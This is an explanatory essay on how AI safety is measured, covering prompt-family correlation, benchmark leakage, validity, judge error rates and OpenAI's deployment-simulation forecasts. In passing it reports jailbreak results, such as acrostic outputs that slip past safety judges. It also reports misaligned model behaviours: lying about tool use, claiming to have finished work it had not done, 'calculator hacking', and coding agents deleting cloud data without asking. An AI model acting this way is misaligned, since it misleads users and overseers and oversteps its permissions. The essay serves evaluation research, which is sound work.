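where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. At ρ = 0 the results are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 every prompt in a family gives the same result. With *m* = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones.

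Using 153 in the formula for a clean result raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, because the correction was designed for variances. She recommends a beta-binomial model instead, which gives each family its own failure rate. With the same *m* and ρ, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%, which is lower than the approximation but still about twice the bound for independent prompts.

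Adding more variants of the same requests soon adds little independent evidence. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested each model on 213,475 prompts, including 173,743 harmful variants of 200 HarmBench behaviours in 60 languages. If ρ were 0.1 here too, those variants would be equivalent to just under 2,000 independent prompts, and adding more could never raise that number above 2,000 (200/0.1). The variants were still useful for finding failures, since three of the models, including Llama-3.3-70B, each complied with at least one variant of every behaviour they had refused as originally written.

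### How collections age

A collection can also lose coverage after its makers publish it. Developers may train on the published prompts, either deliberately or by gathering web pages that contain them. A model may then learn to refuse those exact prompts without becoming safer on similar ones. MLCommons keeps the official prompts for its safety benchmark private, and withholds its jailbreaks partly to prevent this, so most outsiders have to rely on its own description of what the tests cover.

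The accuracy of the safety filter Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, and publication appears to explain the drop. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* suggests that the public prompts may have leaked into the training data, but acknowledges that it can't prove this.

The drop in accuracy may also come from the mix of prompts, since the public group includes 500 harmless prompts and the new group only ten. The mix makes little difference for Qwen3Guard, whose accuracy on harmful prompts alone still falls from about 90% to about a third. But it explains nearly all of the drop from 51.1% to 24.8% for another filter, LlamaGuard-3-8B. That filter let most prompts through, so it did well on harmless prompts but caught only a fifth to a quarter of the harmful ones in either group.

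The new prompts also differed in kind. Many were set in business or research, and their author may have favoured attacks he expected to work. One example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). Many people could ask that innocently, so a filter that allows it may have a different policy. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

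Memorisation also doesn't fit well with the results for older jailbreaks. Across all the filters, the error rate was over 50% on two public collections of jailbreaks, one of which dates from 2022 and 2023. On the blunter requests in JailbreakBench, which is also public, it was between 9% and 28%, depending on the category. If the filters succeeded mainly because they had seen the prompts in training, they should have done well on the old jailbreaks too.

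Tests with reworded prompts support the same conclusion. If models had only memorised refusals to published requests, rewording the requests should usually make the models less safe. In 20 comparisons between a reworded set and the original, Zhou and colleagues found six significant differences, and in five of those the models were safer on the reworded set. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) similarly found that models often answer a paraphrase correctly after getting the original question wrong, and warns that sensitivity to wording can look like leakage. The change in the kind of prompt therefore probably explains much of Qwen3Guard's drop, though leakage may have contributed. A better test would use new prompts written in the same way as the old ones, just as Recht and colleagues tried to follow ImageNet's original method when collecting new photographs.

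Chat logs become outdated as people find new uses for chatbots. The first WildChat release ends in May 2024, so it contains nothing about later events. It probably contains few of the long tasks that newer models can do, since people had little reason to ask for them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes predicting rare failures from smaller samples, and its authors hope past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. They also suggest small trial releases, which would at least provide newer queries.

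Finding no failures in a log of past conversations is weaker evidence if people now use the model in new ways. If a share *w* of today's conversations is of a kind missing from the log, the model might fail on all of them. After *n* logged conversations with no failures, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is therefore about 3/*n* + *w*. With *n* = 10,000 and *w* = 1%, the bound is about 1.03%, compared with 0.03% if the log missed nothing. Taking more conversations from the same log can't bring the bound below 1%.

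## Validity: whether the score measures safety

An upper bound on a failure rate is only useful if the test counts the right responses as failures. A model could answer a million prompts with no recorded failures because the prompts were harmless or because the judge missed the failures. These are problems of validity, the degree to which a measurement supports the conclusions people draw from it.

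Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is claimed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of an intelligence test taken by children who do not all speak its language. The test has low construct validity because the scores partly reflect knowledge of the language. Content validity is the degree to which test items belong to the domain they represent and cover it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mentions a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses its questions would not show whether a model struggles with larger numbers. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. For example, a model might answer neatly written medical questions correctly but do worse when patients describe their own symptoms.

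### From a concept to a number

In *Measurement Validity* (2002), the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier urged researchers to separate disputes about a concept from problems in measuring it. In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues adapt Adcock and Collier's framework to AI. The framework has four levels: a broad idea with all its possible meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements.

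Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The broad concept covers every group and every kind of insult. Researchers might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and define demeaning text by patterns such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. The instrument could then be a set of instructions for annotators, who count the patterns in each output. If the definition omits common slurs, counting more carefully will not help, and researchers need to change the definition. They need to repair the instrument if a bug drops one pattern from the total, though the definition may be fine.

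The same steps lie behind safety scores from both kinds of data:

| Level | HarmBench | OpenAI's traffic estimate for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Broad idea | Safety | Safety |
| Definition | The model does not attempt requests that would break laws or widely held norms | Outputs comply with the harassment policy |
| Instrument | 510 behaviours, an attack method and a judge | Recent conversations with new final replies, labelled automatically |
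| Measurement | Attack success rate | 99.9534% of outputs comply |

Both numbers could be accurate without measuring much of what people mean by safety. Neither would reveal a model that gives bad medical advice. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, a definition other researchers increasingly question. They point out that a definition can be precise and still be bad. If a response counted as unsafe whenever it contained the word "hibiscus", a judge could apply the rule perfectly, but the score would be useless as a measure of safety.

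Many benchmarks rest on disputed definitions. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned a concept with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Most of the benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning or coding, and just 8.1% concern alignment, so these percentages describe language-model testing in general. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them coded. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 38% grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

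Yu and colleagues describe the usual safety score as a proxy of a proxy, because the prompts are a proxy for safety and the score is a proxy for the model's behaviour on those prompts. In their example, a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Users' exposure to harm may not have halved, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to harm.

### Who decides the right answer

Someone who doubts that a photograph shows a dog can check by looking at it. Crowdworkers disagreed about many ImageNet pictures, but the pictures contained most of the evidence they needed.

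A comment's toxicity depends on who reads it. Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable labels that everyone agrees on, so an evaluator has to choose whose judgement to use. In their example, sociolinguists would be good at spotting patterns in demeaning language, while members of the groups it targets would know from experience what demeans them. Crowdworkers would cost least but might need more training. A majority vote hides any consistent differences between groups of raters. Yu and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat such differences as information about whose values a benchmark reflects.

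Whoever writes an adversarial prompt largely decides whether it counts as harmful, because including a request in the set amounts to labelling it harmful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that even AdvBench contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. They think no universal definition of harmfulness exists. They would instead measure how hard it is to make a model depart from what its developer intended, using only content that most or all developers consider harmful.

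That proposal gives evaluators written policies to check the labels against, which makes comparisons between attacks fairer. But the score then measures obedience to the developer rather than safety. A model whose developer forbids very little could follow every rule and still do harm, and a prompt set restricted to what nearly everyone forbids leaves out the harms that companies disagree about. The proposal is therefore sensible for research on attacks but poorly suited to deciding whether a product is safe to sell.

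Recorded conversations have no labels, so evaluators have to judge them afterwards, as they do toxic comments. They often can't tell what the user wanted the answer for. But they didn't write the prompts, so they have less reason to see them all as harmful.

### "Harmful" prompts that are harmless to answer

Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear failure of content validity in the 160 requests they sent repeatedly to a Llama 2 model. Junjie Chu and colleagues wrote these requests based on the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, with ten for each of 16 kinds of violation. Even without an attack, the requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. In some categories, including adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

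Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to see whether rates that high meant the models were very unsafe. One request is for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering many of the 160 requests would not violate any reasonable reading of the companies' policies.

The political activities category shows how such requests can produce a false conclusion. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than in any other, even though OpenAI prohibited political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten requests with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force, under which users could not "perform or facilitate" political campaigning or lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. They concluded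 that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would not violate it for two.

The one clear violation was a request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Llama 3 refused. Most of the other requests began with "Can you", so a model could truthfully answer yes without doing anything forbidden. When asked whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 asked for more details and responded as if the user were planning a marketing campaign. A model that refused the clear violation and answered the other nine requests would have a 90% failure rate in this category without clearly breaching the policy.

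The split of one, seven and two is one team's reading of one company's rules, and another reader might classify some of the borderline requests differently. The original conclusion would still not hold, because if most of a category is arguable, its success rate depends heavily on who judges the requests.

Even with ten genuine violations in every category, comparing the categories would be risky. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to giving a model a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech. Recorded data is better suited to this comparison. If the requests in both categories are random samples of what users sent, a higher violation rate in one means that the model complies with that kind of harmful request more often in use.

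### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A good set of prompts still needs a judge. Suppose that a model truly fails on a share α of prompts, and that the evaluator judges one response to each. Chouldechova and colleagues give the average attack success rate that the judge will report as

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags.

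A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. In one paper's example, two models both fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet it reports a failure rate of 60% for the first model and 46% for the second. This happens if it flags 90% of the first model's failures and 30% of its acceptable responses, but only 76% of the second model's failures and 16% of its acceptable responses. The paper also cites a study in which two judges ranked the same two models in opposite orders. A rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge using ChatGPT put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

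Attacks can make judging harder because they often produce strange text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran several attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and collected 6,642 human labels for the responses. It then tested four automated judges, including HarmBench's own, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

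That result applies to difficult cases. To save effort, the researchers asked people to label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which judges seldom get wrong, so accuracy across all responses would be much higher. But an attack that makes thousands of attempts and keeps the responses the judge scores as most harmful finds these difficult cases. The researchers found that much of the apparent success of such attacks came from harmless responses that the judge wrongly flagged.

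Judges can also miss real failures when an attack disguises them. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on responses to Chinese prompts. One of the two attacks that worked best on the models had them write acrostics, and no judge caught more than 14% of the resulting unsafe responses. In the wider test, one judge wrongly flagged 69% of the safe responses. The reference labels came partly from a model, with experts checking samples, so these percentages contain some error.

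### The same judge on rare and common failures

Even when a judge's error rates are fixed, the reliability of its flags differs greatly between the two kinds of data. A hypothetical judge might catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag only 0.1% of acceptable responses, which is far better than the judges above. An evaluator might use it on 500 adversarial prompts, of which 100 cause a failure, and on 100,000 recorded conversations, of which ten contain one.

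| | Adversarial prompts | Recorded conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 500 | 100,000 |
| True failures | 100 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 9 |
| False flags | 0.4 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99.6% | about 8% |
| True failure rate | 20% | 0.01% |
| Failure rate according to the judge | 18.1% | 0.109% |

On the adversarial set, the judge slightly understates the failure rate because it misses ten failures. On the recorded conversations, it overstates the rate about elevenfold, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags across 99,990 acceptable responses. False flags outnumber correct ones whenever fewer than about one response in 900 is a failure.

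An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If *p* is the share of responses that the judge flags, rearranging the earlier formula gives

α = (*p* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. Applying it to the table recovers the true rates of 20% and 0.01%.

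When failures are rare, the correction requires a very precise estimate of the false positive rate. If the evaluator believes the rate is 0.10% but it is really 0.11%, the formula gives an estimate of 21 failures in the 100,000 conversations instead of ten. If the rate is really 0.09%, the estimate falls slightly below zero, which is impossible. The same mistakes would change the estimate for the adversarial set by about a hundredth of a percentage point. To measure a false positive rate near 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 points, people would have to label about 100,000 acceptable responses, which is about as much work as labeling the original conversations.

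A study outside safety testing shows the same pattern with real error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The model recognised 87.1% of true matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of other pairs. Correcting for these errors changed the match rate by less than one percentage point where about 20% of pairs appeared to match, and made the most difference where only 5% to 8% did. At those error rates, an apparent match rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 2%.

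People can remove most of the false alarms more simply by reading the 109 or so flagged conversations. They would keep the nine real failures, but if they read only a small random sample of the rest, they would almost certainly miss the tenth. Missed failures matter more when the judge misses most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, found that one judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of problem in real conversations. When such a judge flags nothing, the formula has nothing to correct, and the true rate remains unknown until people label some conversations themselves.

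*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates can also create a false difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want studies to report the judge's accuracy for each model and each attack. An evaluator who uses both adversarial prompts and records of real activity would also need to report accuracy for each kind of data, since a judge that works well on jailbreaks may not work well on ordinary requests for advice.

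### What the judge does not know about the user

Even an accurate judge can only assess the information it is given. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues) gives the example of someone asking how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat somewhat less and exercise more is probably fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

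To measure how much such facts matter, the researchers wrote general questions about health and money, based on what people ask on Reddit, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in health care and financial advice wrote profiles of invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each response for safety from 1 to 7, once with no information about the user and once for each profile.

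Without a profile, the average ratings were close to 5, or safe. For highly vulnerable users, the same responses averaged about 3, or somewhat unsafe. The drop appeared for all three models and for both subjects. For users with low vulnerability, the ratings rose slightly, so the judge had been a little too strict without their profiles.

Users might mention the important facts themselves, and the model could then adjust its advice. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They tried the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists largely overlapped, and the choice between them made no significant difference. For highly vulnerable users, the extra facts raised the rating from about 3 to almost 4, but the ratings from the judge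 with the full profile and the judge without it still differed by about one point.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe financial advice, though better with explicit harms such as violence. A judge told that a user is highly vulnerable may also mark down any answer, good or bad. Kempermann and colleagues could have tested for this by having o3 rate an answer that an expert wrote for that user. A high rating would have made the models' low ratings easier to trust.

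Both kinds of data lack context about the user. A typical adversarial prompt has no real user at all. This matters little if the prompt asks for a bomb recipe, which is dangerous whoever receives it. Chat logs come from real users, but evaluators see only what those users typed. Someone in WildChat who asked about dieting may not have mentioned an eating disorder, and neither a better judge nor a larger sample would reveal it. Evaluators can invent user profiles, as Kempermann and colleagues did, but then they have to estimate how many real users resemble each one.

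### Findings that need no rate

Red-teamers can reply that much of this criticism does not apply to findings meant only to prove that a dangerous response is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call such a finding an "existence proof". It is valid no matter how unusual the prompt was or how many attempts it took.

An existence proof still has to be reproducible, which can be difficult when the model's output is partly random. If a harmful response appears once in 10,000 tries, a colleague who repeats the prompt 100 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. Whoever finds the response should therefore report the exact model version, settings and number of tries, and keep the original record.

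The output also has to be harmful, and automated verdicts are weak evidence of that. HarmBench's judge and the people who labelled responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could both count a malicious program as harmful even if it would not run. Under such rules, a confirmed success may prove that the model was willing to help, but not that its help was useful. An expert can check whether the help was useful far more easily for one response than for 500. For a contested harm such as stereotyping, experts may disagree even about a single response.

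Recorded data can also provide existence proofs. A harmful reply in a chat log shows that the failure has happened outside a test, with a real user. Red teaming is better for finding harms so serious that it would be reckless to wait for one to appear in a log.

One harmful response proves that a model can produce it, but a count of such responses doesn't by itself show which of two models is safer. If a team finds 40 harmful responses from one model and ten from another, the first may be less safe, or the team may have spent more time on it. To tell which, the team needs the rate of harmful responses for each model, which requires a defensible set of prompts and a judge whose errors are known.

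## How well each kind of test predicts behaviour in use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from both kinds of data with counts of what a series of ChatGPT models did after release. Only a company with its own deployment traffic, in this case OpenAI, can make those counts. One set of forecasts came from ordinary recorded conversations, and the other came from the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's collection of conversations on which earlier models had done badly.

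### Simulating a release

Deployment simulation tests a new model, X, before anyone outside the company has used it. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with a released model, Y. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message and have X write the next reply in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the researchers add any that matter to their list. For each item on the list, a language model with fixed instructions judges every new reply. The share of replies it flags, written *r*(X → Y), is the forecast. After X is released, the same judge checks a sample of X's real replies, which gives the actual rate, *r*(X).

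X writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation leaves out how users would respond to that reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not improve the estimates much.

They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they reply. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, business accounts, the coding tool Codex and outside programmers' software. They applied the same exclusions before and after release, so even a perfect forecast for the conversations they studied could be wrong for those they left out, such as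 Temporary Chats in which people ask about things they find embarrassing.

The list had 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others were ways of misleading the user, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

The main test used GPT-5.4. The researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team applied the method retrospectively.

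### Ordinary conversations against hard ones

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Nine kinds of disallowed content appeared in both the simulation and the Production Benchmarks, so the three releases gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 (92%), and the Production Benchmarks did so in seven (54%).

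Much of that gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the six misses by the hard conversations. None of the models had failed a single extremism prompt, so the benchmark predicted no change, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. That is fair, since a test that every model passes gives no warning. But extremism was very rare in use. Even after the largest change, a nearly 18-fold rise, the rate was 2.0 per 100,000 replies, or around four cases in a sample of 200,000. Without extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the hard conversations seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the hard conversations were right nine times and the simulation eight, neither much better than chance.

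Forecasting an actual rate from hard conversations takes a further step, because models fail on them far more often than in normal use. For each category, the researchers took three earlier models and compared the failure rate on the hard conversations, *x*, with the rate in use, *q*. They fitted the line

log *q* = α log *x* + β

and used it to convert GPT-5.4's score. This is more flexible than dividing by a fixed number, as OpenAI does in its test for gender bias, but it estimates two unknowns from only three points. The table shows some of the results, as failures per 100,000 replies.

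| Failure | GPT-5.4 in use | Simulation | Hard conversations | GPT-5.2 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

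The worst estimates from the hard conversations came from failure rates of zero. GPT-5.4 did not fail on any of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line predicted a failure rate about one-sixteenth of the real one.

To compare the methods formally, the researchers scored each forecast *p* by how surprising it made the outcome. If the judge flagged *K* of *N* replies, the score is

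−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in six of the nine categories and on average. To see whether luck could explain the average, the researchers switched the winner and loser in every possible combination of categories. Of the 512 combinations, 24 gave the simulation at least as large an advantage, so *p* = 0.0469.

That figure had changed twice. The forecasts from before the release gave *p* = 0.135, which is not significant, and the April forecasts gave 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in their estimates from the hard conversations, and correcting it made the simulation's advantage smaller. They say the final result should not count as confirmatory.

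The evidence for ordinary conversations is therefore decent but not strong, and it comes from a comparison with only one collection of hard conversations, which OpenAI did not design for forecasting. Prompts like those in HarmBench, which did not come from users, would probably predict behaviour in use less well, but the study did not test them.

### The guess that nothing will change

A company that already measures failures in its traffic can make a simpler forecast, that each failure will be as common with the new model as with the old one. The study's primary hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this forecast, but the results did not support it. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.6567). If the two methods were equally accurate, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times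 in three.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across the 20 categories and three releases. Almost any informed guess would correlate highly with the actual rates, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the rates in the paper give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a guess that rates would not change. The median error is roughly 1.5-fold for both.

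Two or three categories largely determine the average score, because errors on common failures affect it most. The simulation would have come out ahead if the score had excluded fabricated facts, whose frequency it badly underestimated. It also predicted almost exactly that lying about tools would triple, and without that success it would have lost by much more. A test this sensitive to single categories could easily miss a modest advantage.

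Williams and colleagues found that the simulation beat the guess of no change on eight of the 11 failures whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but on only three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, discusses the comparison only for the first group. Picking out those failures afterwards biases the comparison against the guess of no change, which is wrong by at least 1.5-fold for every one of them. Large changes matter most in deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows before release which failures will change that much.

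The simulation forecast large changes, of at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's actual rates, in eight categories. Four changed that much in the forecast direction and one more came close, but the other three moved the opposite way. Eight cases are few, and part of the error arises because simulated and real rates differ even for the same model. For its direction forecasts, the team compared one simulation with another so that errors common to both would largely cancel out.

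### Errors from the simulation and from changing traffic

The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

A forecast can fail because the simulated conditions differ from the live product or because the new model's users send different messages. To separate these, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own traffic. Both the model and the conversations then match real use, so apart from chance, any remaining error must come from the simulated conditions. The full error is the product of two ratios:

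*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)]

The first ratio on the right is the error from the simulated conditions, and the second is the error from using an older model's conversations. These errors can cancel out. If faulty tools halved a failure rate and the older conversations doubled it, the forecast would appear accurate despite both errors.

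Most of the largest errors came from the simulated conditions. If the simulation had matched the live product exactly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search today may return different results from the same search last month.

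This suggests that recorded conversations with one model can stand in fairly well for conversations with the next. But these models came out within months of each other and people used them for similar things. The researchers warn against expecting the same accuracy when a new model can do something quite different.

Under a single model, the rate of a typical failure varied more from week to week than it changed from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. This helps explain why the guess of no change is hard to beat. It also means that the actual rate depends on when it is measured, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers chose the period from seven to 21 days after release. They had drawn their conversations from a long period of earlier traffic, and now think the most recent weeks might have worked better.

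The audit for unlisted failures has been tested less. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the audit found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. At that rate, 700,000 replies would contain about 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten would be at most 0.5%. This conclusion depends on the audit never missing a failure that occurs at least ten times, and the only evidence for that is one fairly common failure that it caught.

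### The same judge before and after release

Although OpenAI studied its own models, using its own traffic and judge, there are good reasons to take the results seriously. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and reported that the main one failed. They also corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000, although the copying error had favoured their method.

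Using the same judge for the forecast and the outcome is more of a problem. Harmful replies that the judge misses are left out of both, so the two can agree while both are too low. False alarms also count towards both. Nine of the 11 kinds of disallowed content had measured rates below 40 per 100,000. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 10,000 would add about ten per 100,000 to a category both before and after release, making the forecast look more accurate than it was. The judge's false alarm rate must be lower than that for self-harm and extremism, where it flagged fewer than five replies per 100,000 in total. For the other categories, we can't tell from the study how many flags were correct.

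Williams and colleagues reused judging instructions that OpenAI had already checked for its system cards. However, in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms for fabricated facts. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI noted that the judge for that category was known to be less precise. That category contributed more than any other to the simulation predicting worse than the guess of no change, so a better judge might change the result in either direction.

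### Use in later system cards

In the GPT-5.5 card in April, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. By the GPT-5.6 card in July, it considered the method more thoroughly validated. For that card, it simulated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-5.5's traffic and reported the difference. It also compared the simulated GPT-5.5 with the real one. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but it could not explain several of those for misaligned behaviour.

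The card does not report how the April forecasts for GPT-5.5 turned out. OpenAI said it had changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison and would prioritize such checks in future. In April, the company forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant change from GPT-5.5, so most of the more than sixfold gap probably comes from new ways of measuring. A forecast can only be checked if the company keeps its measuring procedure the same until the results are in, which is hard to do while also trying to improve that procedure.

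The same problem affects the only older forecast that can be roughly compared. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated about 47 harassment violations per 100,000 outputs, and the study later measured 63. If the judge was the same, that forecast was closer to the measured rate than the improved simulation's 36.5.

Coding agents are harder to simulate, since one task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A third model was given the real and simulated endings of a task and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close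 to the 50% expected from guessing, when the model simulating the tools had access to the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the failure rates were also similar to the real ones, which realistic endings alone do not guarantee.

This version has had one encouraging result. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 when employees used it for coding. OpenAI then monitored real use inside the company and found increases of similar size, though the card does not give the forecast and observed figures side by side.

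In September, OpenAI ran the simulation for GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 employee tasks. The judge flagged 34 of Astra's endings as serious, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The simulated endings were a little less convincing than in the best earlier test, passing for real 42.6% of the time. OpenAI published the card on the day it released Astra, so the card could not include results from after release, and its sections on safety and alignment contain no forecast for ChatGPT users.

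### Public conversations in place of private ones

Evaluators outside OpenAI cannot sample its traffic, but they can download WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on the main study, tested it as a substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. They took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations, had newer models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. Their post covers five models, including o3 and GPT-5, while the paper by Williams and colleagues covers only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so some figures differ.

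The WildChat forecasts were surprisingly good, given that the conversations were two to three years old and came from a free service with unusual users. The post puts their average error for the paper's three models at roughly threefold. The paper gives 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from OpenAI's recent traffic. In the post's larger comparison, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within about 11-fold of the real rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat as in use, although the model that wrote the original replies could not have done it.

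An estimate with a threefold error is still very useful to an outsider who has no idea whether a failure affects one reply in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. But most changes from one GPT-5 model to the next were smaller than threefold, so WildChat is a weak guide to which of two similar models is safer. In the paper, comparisons based on WildChat were right about which model was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

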